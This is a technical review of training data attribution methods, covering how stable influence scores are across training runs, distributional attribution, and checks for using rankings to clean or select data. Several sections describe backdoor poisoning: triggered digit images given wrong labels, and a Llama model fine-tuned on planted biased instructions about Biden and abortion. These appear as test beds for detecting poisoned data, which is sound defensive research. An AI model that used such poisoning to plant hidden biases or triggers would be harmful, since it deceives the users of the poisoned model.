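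In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) measured MAGIC again on CIFAR-10 with ten seeds. The average LDS was 0.91 with 1% of the images removed and 0.78 with 5% removed. For a fine-tuned language model with 92 million parameters, it was above 0.99 at both removal rates. The drop on CIFAR-10 probably comes from interactions between examples, since MAGIC predicts the effect of removing a group by adding up its members' effects.

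These results are strong evidence that accurate attribution for a single run is possible. But they aren't directly comparable with the LDS values for averaged models, because fixing the seeds removes seed noise from the retrained models, and removing 1% of the data is a much smaller change than removing half. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to TRAK, which normally averages over several networks to estimate what happens across runs.

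EK-FAC, by contrast, approximates influence functions around one set of trained parameters. If its scores differed between runs only because the runs depended on different examples, the scores should still predict the results of retraining with the same seed, but in these tests they mostly didn't. So at least part of the disagreement between influence-function scores from different runs is probably error, even if exact influence also varies between runs.

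### What exact single-run scores cost

For each test example, MAGIC takes three to five times as long as training the model, or about 15 minutes for CIFAR-10 on one A100 graphics processor. Ilyas and Engstrom found TRAK and EK-FAC 20 to 100 times slower than MAGIC for a single test example, but their running time hardly grows with more test examples. By these figures, MAGIC stops being faster somewhere between 20 and 100 test examples. That point could come much earlier, since Park and colleagues reported that TRAK took only 20 minutes with 20 CIFAR-10 networks.

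Chen and colleagues tried to reduce the computation needed to score influence on many predictions. Differentiation is linear, so one backward pass can handle any weighted sum of test losses, such as the average loss on 500 images. Separate scores for the 500 images normally take 500 passes. Chen and colleagues estimated these scores from fewer passes, each using a well-chosen combination of the losses. Each pass also needed an extra forward calculation.

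On CIFAR-10, the SPELL method had an LDS of 0.34 with 50 passes and 0.45 with 100, compared with 0.91 for the full calculation. The other method, MAGE, reproduced the table of scores with a relative error of 0.16 from 100 passes, but its LDS was 0.34. The table's error depends mostly on the test images with the largest scores, whereas every image counts equally in the LDS. So far, the versions that need less computation lose more than half of the LDS that makes MAGIC attractive.

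### When a tiny change derails training

MAGIC also needs training to be smooth, which means a small change in an example's weight changes the gradient through training only slightly. Doubling that change should then roughly double its effect. Ilyas and Engstrom say that many standard training procedures aren't smooth. One workaround is to train normally for a few hundred steps and treat the result as the starting point. MAGIC then can't measure any example's effect during those first steps.

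Without smoothness, an exact leave-one-out score may have little meaning. Removing one image might slightly change the parameters early in training, and that change could eventually lead the run to a different minimum of the loss, much as a new seed would. The score would be correct for that run, but any other tiny change might have had as large an effect.

This could be one reason why LOO scores on CoMNIST agreed no better than chance in the 2021 experiment. The networks may have depended on different images in each run, or removing an image may have acted mostly as a random disturbance. Removing several images that should be irrelevant would help distinguish these possibilities. If each removal changes the test loss about as much as removing a supposedly influential image, most of the effect is random disturbance.

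*MathaMAGICal* (2026), which tests MAGIC on a model that is acquiring a new capability, also finds that MAGIC's validity depends on the training recipe. The quantity that MAGIC carries backward became too large for the computer to represent over a full run. If it grows by 1% per step, it is more than $10^{43}$ times its original size after 10,000 steps, which is too large for ordinary 32-bit numbers.

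Other methods follow a single run more approximately. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) traces this work to Hara and colleagues, who asked what would happen if training skipped an example at one step. In-Run Data Shapley, which *Challenges in Enabling Private Data Valuation* (2026) also describes, assigns credit to examples after each step. It builds on the Shapley value, which averages an example's contribution over the sets of other examples it could join, but it doesn't require retraining on those sets.

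*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) finds that a major source of error in these methods is a formula that assumes a different optimizer from the one used in training. The paper corrects this for AdamW, a common optimizer that scales the step size separately for each parameter. Even after the correction, the rankings of examples within a step were less accurate at higher learning rates and when more training remained. An early example's effect passes through thousands of later steps, so small errors have more time to build up.

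### An exact score for one seed is not an average over seeds

Attribution scores that are exact for one seed may not hold for others. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (Heidari, Arefin and colleagues, 2026) describes datamodels that allow the effect of one group of training examples to depend on which other groups are present. One experiment used only eight groups, so the researchers could train a small transformer on all 256 possible combinations. This gave exact attribution scores for a fixed seed, but they warn that the results do not give the expectation over training randomness. Estimating that expectation from 20 seeds would take 5,120 training runs.

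They also note that many test questions answered by one model don't count as independent repetitions. A thousand questions can measure one run precisely without showing what another run would produce.

*MathaMAGICal* likewise notes that MAGIC's rankings of blocks of training data may not hold for another seed. Exact single-run scores are still useful for describing all possible runs, because averaging them over enough seeds gives the expected effect of a small change in the data. The individual scores can't be recovered from that average. For each test example, averaging MAGIC scores over 20 seeds would take about 60 to 100 times as much compute as one training run.

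### Influence on a distribution of models

Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that even the average leaves out too much. In their framework, distributional training data attribution, a dataset determines a probability distribution over trained models, and each training run draws one model from it. An example's influence is the change in this distribution, or in the resulting distribution of test losses, when the example is removed from the dataset.

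Mean influence is the change in the average loss, variance influence is the change in the spread of the losses, and the Wasserstein distance measures how far the whole distribution moves. For two equally long lists of losses, one can compute this distance by sorting both lists, pairing them in order and taking the root mean square of the differences.

Suppose four runs have test losses of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1. Removing example P adds 0.1 to each. Removing example Q changes the losses to 0.5, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.5. P has the greater mean influence (0.1 against 0), but Q has the greater Wasserstein influence (0.28 against 0.1). Removing Q also raises the variance of the losses from 0.005 to 0.125.

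In this framework, disagreement between runs carries information. If $m$ is the test loss in a run and $I$ is the change in that loss when the example is missing, the variance changes by

$$2\,\mathrm{Cov}(m,I)+\mathrm{Var}(I).$$

Removing Q changes the variance because it lowers the loss in the best run and raises it in the worst. An example with the same influence in every run can't change the variance.

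Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a similar case in a synthetic regression task with one input variable. The point $x_{30}$ had the largest mean influence on a chosen prediction, while $x_{31}$ had the largest Wasserstein influence. Removing $x_{31}$ shifted the average prediction only modestly but made predictions vary much more between runs. So even with perfect knowledge of every run, the most influential example depends on whether the user wants to measure the change in the average prediction or in the distribution of predictions.

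One method avoids retraining without each example by training several models on all the data, then shifting each one by its estimated response to the removal. In a test that removed a subset of a dataset of concrete strength measurements, the predicted distribution was closer to that of retrained models than the original distribution was, both in its mean and in Wasserstein distance.

An MNIST experiment used influence functions to find training images whose removal should reduce the variance of an output while hardly changing its mean. Retraining without these images produced the predicted changes. The images differed from those with the greatest effect on the mean. This is encouraging after the 2021 results for influence functions, although a demonstration on selected images doesn't show how accurate the method is for a typical image.

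They also say that leave-one-out retraining is "not broken, just noisy", and report that common attribution methods can approximate the distribution of models retrained without one example. But removing one example from a large dataset barely changes the distribution, so a method that predicted no change at all would also come close. A method would have to beat that prediction to show that it detects the influence of single examples.

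The shifting procedure avoids retraining without each example, but it still requires repeated training on the full data. Estimating a variance also usually takes more runs than estimating a mean. Distributional attribution would therefore be practical for large language models mainly in fine-tuning.

### Does the theory explain unstable influence functions?

Mlodozeniec and colleagues also prove that unrolled differentiation leads to influence functions if training continues for long enough, without assuming that the loss is convex. This is because, near a minimum, the response $r$ in the recursion stops changing when the curvature term $Hr$ equals the missing example's average contribution to the gradient. With $n$ training examples, that contribution is $\frac1n\nabla L(z;\hat\theta)$. Solving for $r$ gives $\frac1n H^{-1}\nabla L(z;\hat\theta)$, the influence-function formula.

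With perfectly flat directions, the result holds for the pseudo-inverse instead. The proof makes several assumptions:

- The Hessian of the loss and the removed example's gradient are bounded and don't change too abruptly, and the parameters and response stay bounded during training.
- The learning rate shrinks towards zero, but slowly enough that training can still travel any distance.
- At the minima, the removed example's gradient has no component in the perfectly flat directions, and any nonzero curvature stays above some fixed positive value.
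- Training that starts near the minima converges to them quickly enough.

The result covers runs that end at a local minimum. At a saddle point, where the loss curves downward in some directions, the response can grow without limit. Even at a minimum, the full response may include a part in the flat directions that depends on the history of the run. On the concrete data, that part hardly affected the predictions. The correlation between unrolled differentiation and influence functions reached about 0.9 late in training, and smaller learning rates gave better agreement.

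The theorem applies at whichever minimum a run reaches, so correct scores can differ between runs, but it doesn't explain the near-zero correlations from 2021.

The proof also requires every nonzero curvature to be bounded away from zero, which excludes the nearly flat directions suspected of being the main cause of the instability. It doesn't specify how long training must last for the result to hold. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 0.001, a constant push would produce a response only 95 times its size after 1,000 steps, while the influence-function formula multiplies it by 1,000. The formula would therefore greatly overestimate the effect along that direction. Unrolled differentiation follows the actual number of steps, so it may give more stable scores.

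A direct test would compare influence functions with MAGIC on the same trained networks, then compare each method's scores across seeds. If the two methods agreed within each run, the variation in scores would reflect real differences between runs. If only the influence function scores varied wildly across seeds, the variation would come from errors in the influence function formula.

### f-INE

*f-INE* includes training randomness in its definition of influence. Suppose someone flips a coin to decide whether to leave a training example out, trains the model and shows an observer the test loss. The example is influential if the observer can easily tell whether it was left out.

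The observer can make two kinds of error. A type I error is deciding that the example was missing when training used it, and a type II error is the reverse. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the rates of these errors, the Gaussian influence score is

$$\mu=\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)-\Phi^{-1}(\beta),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. If the losses with and without the example follow normal distributions with the same spread, the size of $\mu$ is the distance between their means in standard deviations. The sign gives the direction of the effect.

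With $\mu=1$, an observer who accepts a 5% false positive rate misses 74% of removals. The removal of a single example can be much harder to detect. If it changes the loss by 0.001 and changing the seed varies the loss by 0.1, $\mu$ is only 0.01, and the observer guesses correctly 50.2% of the time.

Each example has a curve relating the two error rates, and the curves of two examples can cross. When they do, as with $d_1$ and $d_2$, neither example is more influential for every purpose. *f-INE* uses a theorem from differential privacy, the study of how much a published result reveals about one person's data. When a process combines many similar random steps, its curve approaches the curve for telling apart two normal distributions, much as sums of many random numbers approach a normal distribution. Every example then has a single score $\mu$, so all examples can be ranked.

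This still doesn't settle the choice between $d_1$ and $d_2$. An example that matters in only a tenth of runs doesn't simply shift a normal distribution, and you can't tell from a single number whether its effect is small and reliable or large and rare.

Estimating $\mu$ directly from the definition would take hundreds of training runs with and without the example. *f-INE* replaces them with a two-stage algorithm:

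1. After each pass through the data, it draws two random batches and adds the example to one of them. For each batch, it computes the average dot product between the training gradients and the test gradient. It also trains a second model from a different initialization and subtracts that model's signal, to make measurements from successive passes less dependent on each other. The result is one list of values with the example and one without it.
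2. It tries many thresholds for telling the two lists apart, converts the error rates at each threshold into a value of $\mu$, and keeps the value with the largest magnitude.

Under the theory, an influence of $\mu$ in each of $k$ steps adds up to at most $\mu\sqrt{k}$ overall, so an influence of 0.1 per step could reach 1 after 100 steps. This is only an upper limit, so the example with the greatest influence per step may not have the greatest influence on the final model.

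The algorithm also departs from the definition in a more basic way, because both models train on the example throughout and only the batches used for measurement leave it out. The score therefore measures whether the example's gradient stands out from those of other examples, which is closer to TracIn than to deleting the example and retraining.

### Can one run reveal the variation between initializations?

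Values collected during one run vary with the batch and the stage of training. They can't show how an example's influence would vary between initializations, because the main model is initialized only once. The second model has another initialization, but the algorithm uses that model only to subtract a signal.

Suppose an example helps throughout training for half of all initializations and harms throughout for the other half. Its score could then be large in every run, but positive in some and negative in others. A user who saw only one run could not tell that the sign might change in the next.

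The best evidence for *f-INE*'s stability is a comparison with LESS over three seeds on Llama-3.1-8B, where *f-INE*'s coefficient of variation (standard deviation relative to the mean) was 64% lower. It was also lower for the highest-ranked examples alone, and for both of the topics on which the researchers had biased the training data.

All three runs started from the same pretrained model, so their differences reflect only the randomness of fine-tuning. Training models from several initializations, with several data orders for each, would show how much of the variation comes from each source. If the scores differ mainly between initializations, collecting more checkpoints from one run won't make them reliable for another run.

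## Can unstable scores still find mislabelled and poisoned data?

An influence ranking is good enough for cleaning a dataset if it puts most of the bad examples near the top, even if their order changes when the model is retrained. Explaining a single prediction requires a more stable ranking, because a user who names five training images as the reason for the prediction needs those five to stay at the top after retraining.

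Suppose 100 of 1,000 training examples are bad and score two standard deviations above the rest on average, while all other variation in the scores is noise that changes with every run. The scores from two runs have a correlation of only 0.26, and their top 100s share about 39 examples. But the top 200 in either run contain about 81 of the 100 bad examples, compared with 20 in a random 200. Averaging the scores over four runs halves the noise and raises the number of bad examples in the top 100 from about 61 to about 94.

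Unstable scores can find mislabelled and poisoned examples only if those examples stay at the same end of the ranking from run to run. The 2021 results for influence functions suggested that some examples get large scores whose sign changes between runs. If so, about half of the bad examples could rank at the bottom.

Mistakes also do less harm if a person checks the flagged examples, since a false alarm then wastes only a moment, whereas automatic deletion would remove a good example.

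### Poisoned images

Karthikeyan and Søgaard proposed testing influence methods with poisoned data because the researcher knows in advance which examples are responsible. They used a backdoor attack, which adds a pattern called a trigger to some training images of one class and labels them as another class. The network learns to predict the second class for images that contain the trigger.

The MNIST attack added a trigger to 100 training images of a 0 and relabelled them as 1. The test images were 100 other zeros with the same trigger, also labelled 1. A similar attack on CoMNIST relabelled images of the letter A as B. If the network classifies a zero with the trigger as a 1, the poisoned training images are the obvious cause, so a good method should score them highest.

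The researchers trained 20 networks on the poisoned data and averaged the scores across them to get the expected influence. They compared the mean score of the poisoned images with the mean scores of the clean images in each class. The poisoned images stood out under every method on MNIST, but on CoMNIST they stood out only under Grad-Cos and the two forms of TracIn.

A method's stability was a poor predictor of whether it passed. On CoMNIST, the single-run top-10% overlaps in the earlier baseline ranged from 23% to 61% for the three methods that passed and from 25% to 65% for the three that failed.

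Karthikeyan and Søgaard nevertheless say that the least sensitive methods, in which they include Grad-Cos, did worst in the poisoning test. That is fair for Representer Point Selection and Grad-Dot, but Grad-Cos passed on both datasets. The paper's introduction also lists Grad-Cos among the methods that failed on one dataset, which contradicts its results section.

The test is easier than a real search because it compares group averages. Even for a single network, the average for the poisoned group covers 100 training images and 100 test images, or 10,000 scores. If the poisoned images scored only a tenth of a standard deviation above the others and the noise in each score were independent, the gap between the averages would be about ten times its standard error and easy to see in a bar chart. But the top 100 for a typical test image would contain only about 12 poisoned images, compared with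 the ten expected by chance. Counting the poisoned images near the top of each ranking would have been a better measure.

The poisoned training images also have the same label as the test images, so a method that mostly gives high scores to matching labels, as Grad-Cos seems to do in two-class tasks, will rank them above clean images with the other label even if it doesn't detect the trigger. There is evidence that it detected the trigger only if it ranks them above clean images with the *same* label.

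### Biased instructions in a language model

*f-INE* includes a test that does count poisoned examples near the top of the ranking. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on LIMA, a small set of instructions with good answers, after adding 50 instructions with subtly negative answers about Joe Biden and 50 about abortion. The poisoning increased negative responses by 40% for Biden and 60% for abortion, compared with a model trained on the clean data. They then scored every training instruction by its influence on ten multiple-choice questions about each topic.

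Their method scores an example by how easily its presence can be detected. Averaged over three training runs, the top 20% of its ranking contained more than 60% of the biased Biden instructions, compared with 44% for LESS, the version of TracIn for language models. The top 20% of a random ranking would contain 20% of them.

LESS found more than twice as many biased instructions as chance would, although its scores varied considerably more between runs than the new method's. The new method did even better, but this may be because of how it uses the gradient similarities rather than because its scores vary less. LESS averages the similarities over checkpoints, whereas the new method compares their whole distributions. For one biased instruction, which asked for a short story about Biden's childhood, the similarities were high at a few of the 100 checkpoints but ordinary on average. LESS gave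 it a score of 0.04, while the new method gave it 2.64, which put it in the top 10%.

A text search for "Biden" would be a useful baseline. The published examples of biased instructions all contain his name, so a search might find nearly all of them without computing gradients. Influence scores would be more valuable for poisoned text that doesn't mention its target.

### Why wrong labels are easier to find

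To find mislabelled data, researchers usually rank training examples by self-influence, which is an example's influence score on itself. Pruthi and colleagues explain that a mislabelled example is an outlier, so training on it changes the model a lot, and that this change lowers the loss on the example's wrong label. Both effects raise its self-influence.

A mislabelled example can have much higher self-influence than a correctly labelled one. Suppose a two-class network assigns a probability of 95% to the label of a correctly labelled image and 5% to the label of a mislabelled one. The errors are then 0.05 and 0.95. Under Grad-Dot for the last layer, self-influence is proportional to the squared error, so the mislabelled image scores 361 times as high if the two images' feature vectors have equal lengths. A new seed would have to change the network a great deal to reverse that order.

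But a network trained long enough can memorize the wrong labels, and then the gap closes. Pruthi and colleagues changed 10% of the CIFAR-10 training labels to the wrong class that a network trained on the correct labels scored highest. A network trained on the altered data reached 99.6% training accuracy, so it had learned nearly all of the wrong labels. Checkpoint TracIn, which includes earlier stages of training, still found more than 80% of the mislabelled images in the first 20% of its ranking. Influence functions and Representer Point Selection, which use only the end of training, found less than half. Memorization is a plausible reason for the difference, but the experiment didn't isolate its effect.

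In an MNIST experiment with 20% of the labels wrong, *f-INE* reports that its method recovered mislabelled images only 0.05% better than TracIn on average, 3.83% better than influence functions and 13.85% better than TRAK. *f-INE* also found that TracIn's scores were inconsistent when the data order changed, and argues that such instability makes scores unreliable for cleaning data. But the small gap between its method and TracIn suggests that the instability hardly matters for this task.

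On CIFAR-10, TracIn again nearly matched the new method, while influence functions were 14.04% behind and TRAK 10.21%. The paper reports the variance of the recall over three runs as 0.01 for the new method and 0.02 to 0.03 for the others. If these are variances of a fraction between 0 and 1, the standard deviations are 0.10 to 0.17, about as large as the gaps between the methods. If they are actually standard deviations, the gaps are much more convincing.

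Influence functions have done far worse elsewhere. *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis* (2024) tested them on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, 20% of which had random labels. Finding about 80% of the mislabelled images required checking 75% of the ranking, whether starting from the highest or the lowest scores. This was only slightly better than checking images in random order, which would require checking 80%.

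One possible reason is negative curvature. Self-influence can't be negative when the Hessian is positive definite. But if the damping is too small to remove the negative curvature, a mislabelled image with a large gradient can get a large positive or negative score, so neither end of the ranking will contain most of the mislabelled images.

With the paper's own method, Forward-INF, the first 300 images reportedly included more than 80% of the errors. This is possible only if some of the random labels happened to be correct, because if all 400 were wrong, 300 images could include at most 75% of them. Random assignment among ten classes would leave about 360 wrong labels, in which case at least 288 of the first 300 images must have been mislabelled.

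*Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) recommends using self-influence to decide which labels to check first, and describes it as better grounded in theory than ranking examples by their loss. Loss is still worth trying because it needs no gradients. In the two-class case above, self-influence and loss both rise with the error, so they would rank the examples in the same order if all the feature vectors had the same length.

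### Choosing data to train a new model

Selecting useful training data is harder than finding wrong labels, because the chosen examples must help a different model, usually one trained on much less data. Kocijan and Bowman (2020) tried this in *Influence Functions Do Not Seem to Predict Usefulness in NLP Transfer Learning*. They trained RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs for judging whether one sentence follows from the other. They scored each pair by its influence on the loss on MNLI, another dataset for the same task, then retrained the model on selected parts of SNLI.

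Training on only the highest-ranked or only the lowest-ranked examples gave much worse results than training on a random subset of the same size. Examples from the middle of the ranking did about as well as a random subset or slightly better. No subset did better than the full dataset.

Karthikeyan and Søgaard think these negative results are "easily explained" by unstable scores, since an example that helped one model may not help the next. But if the scores were pure noise, the highest-ranked examples should do as well as a random subset. Kocijan and Bowman had already made this point, concluding that the signal "is not noise" because the drop was too large to be a coincidence. However, they couldn't find a pattern in the selected examples.

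Random signs could explain part of the result. If the same unusual examples had large scores in every run but with random signs, they would fill both ends of the ranking and leave ordinary examples in the middle. Splitting the data by sign would then give two nearly random halves. However, random signs can't explain why performance also fell sharply when Kocijan and Bowman kept *all* the examples with positive scores, about 40% of the data.

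Nobody appears to have tested the instability explanation directly. One test would be to score SNLI examples in several training runs and retrain on those that rank highly in all of them. If this subset still did worse than a random one, instability would not be the main cause. *A Data Based Perspective on Transfer Learning* (2023) studies the wider question of which source data helps by measuring how including or excluding it changes predictions on the new task. It also cites earlier work in which removing whole classes from the source data improved transfer.

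Lack of variety might explain the failure better. In *Refreshing Less, Selecting Better*, Su, Zhang and Zhang (2026) tried to improve a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They used LESS-style scores to choose 1,000 training examples from a pool of 5,000 GSM8K problems and 5,000 general instructions from the Dolly dataset. Without further constraints, the method chose only maths problems every time, and nearly all of them were short. The resulting models answered 26.3% of the test questions correctly, compared with 38.9% for models trained on randomly selected examples.

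When Su and colleagues used the same scores but required equal numbers of examples from both sources and a range of lengths, accuracy rose to 55.3%. The scores were therefore informative, and taking the top of the list was the mistake. The same mistake would explain the 2020 result if the top and bottom of the SNLI ranking were each too uniform and the middle was more varied, but this is only a guess because the two studies used different models and influence methods.

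### Selection studies that repeat the choice

The study of GSM8K and Dolly also shows that a single run can be misleading. Su and colleagues repeated the whole selection with three seeds, drawing a new pool of candidates each time. Random selection gave 52.9% accuracy with one seed, so the other two must have averaged about 32%. When they retrained on the same selection with different training seeds, accuracy varied by up to 8.9 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 4.25. A four-point gain in one run may therefore be due to the seed rather than the selection method.

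Their rankings were fairly stable during one training run. After 40 more training steps, scores that combined old training gradients with new test gradients had a Spearman correlation of 0.952 to 0.991 with fully updated scores, though 10% to 22% of the top tenth changed. This comparison doesn't show whether separate runs would choose the same examples. Comparing the lists from different seeds wouldn't show this either, because each seed had its own pool.

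*A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, by Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026), compares several ways of choosing instructions for Llama-2-7B. They trained three models on each selection and drew three random subsets as a baseline. Selection with LESS gradients gave the best results on three of five tasks, but its advantage shrank as the subsets grew. Random subsets often matched or beat popular methods.

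Their most encouraging result came from dividing the candidates into ten groups by gradient similarity to the target task, then training on 500 examples from each group. The loss on examples of the target task rose fairly steadily from the most similar group to the least similar. Accuracy showed the same pattern on four of the five tasks, but less reliably with newer models. A ranking can evidently be good enough to sort examples into tenths even if the order within each tenth is unreliable.

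Other studies repeat only part of the process. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) averages the final results over five seeds, but all its influence methods compute their scores from one shared checkpoint, so the seeds measure noise from the final training but not from the selection. *Holdout-Loss-Based Data Selection for LLM Finetuning via In-Context Learning* (2025) trained each of its main models once and checked three seeds on one dataset, where the averages were close to the single-run results. *STRIDE* (2026) reports a standard deviation over 66 tasks, which measures variation between tasks, not between runs.

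*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) doesn't use influence scores, but it separates the noise from data selection from the noise from the training seed. For random selections from one web dataset, a model with 1.34 billion parameters had a standard deviation of 0.26 points between selections and 0.41 between training seeds. For a model with 3.33 billion parameters, the figures were 0.45 and 0.09, so repeating only the training would have missed most of the variation. The apparent reversal between the two sizes could be chance, because there were only three seeds for each figure.

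*Coresets from Trajectories* (2025) recomputed its selection scores, which compare how losses change during training, with five seeds on ImageNet. The mean absolute difference between runs was below 0.00001, which the paper calls negligible. But it is hard to tell from this difference how much the ranking changed without knowing the spread of the scores. The overlap between the selected subsets would be easier to interpret.

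Some evidence suggests that selection can also tolerate a change of model. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) used TRAK to score the WikiText-2 training data with GPT-2 before and after fine-tuning, and kept the top 60% each time. Both selections gave a lower loss than a random one, and they did about equally well. But keeping 60% of the data is a lenient test, because two lists can disagree about many individual examples and still discard much the same poor ones.

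### How to check a ranking before using it

These results suggest a procedure for anyone who can afford to train or fine-tune the model a few times.

1. **Retrain at least three times and score the same examples in every run.** Change both the initialization and the data order. If the scores come from a preliminary training run, as they do in LESS, repeat that run too.

2. **Compare the overlap at the top with chance.** Two unrelated rankings of 1,000 examples share about ten of their top 100, and 16 or more would be unusual. It's best to do this separately for each class, because labels alone can raise the overlap to 20% in a balanced two-class task.

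3. **Report the variation along with the mean.** The standard deviation of each score and the number of runs in which it was positive will reveal examples that look helpful in one run and harmful in the next.

4. **Use groups where the question allows it.** Someone who wants to know whether a website or an annotator supplied bad data can average the scores over all the examples from that source. In the tabular study, rankings of groups agreed somewhat better between model variants than rankings of single tasks did. Groups can still share the same noise, so they need the same check.

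5. **Plant some known errors before a search for bad data.** Mislabel 50 examples on purpose and count how many appear in the part of the list that someone will actually inspect. If that part is 20% of the data, a useless ranking will contain about ten of them. Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, especially if the new labels are random.

6. **Remove the chosen data and retrain with several seeds.** Compare the result with removing random sets of the same size and class mix, using the same training seeds for both.

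The last step is necessary even if the ranking is stable. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes that influence estimates for large language models can correspond only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting the data. Overall accuracy can also stay the same while individual predictions change. Bejan and colleagues measure churn, the share of test examples that exactly one of two models gets right. If only the first model is right on 10% of the test examples and only the second is right on another 10%, their accuracy is identical but the churn is 20%. Retraining on the full data with a new seed gives the normal level of churn for comparison.

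The number of retrainings needed depends on the size of the effect. With the standard deviation of 4.25 points that Su and colleagues measured, the difference between two averages of three runs has a standard error of about 3.5 points. It would take about nine runs with the chosen data removed and nine with random data removed for a real difference of four points to be twice its standard error. Fewer runs may be enough if using the same seeds for both sets cancels some of the noise.
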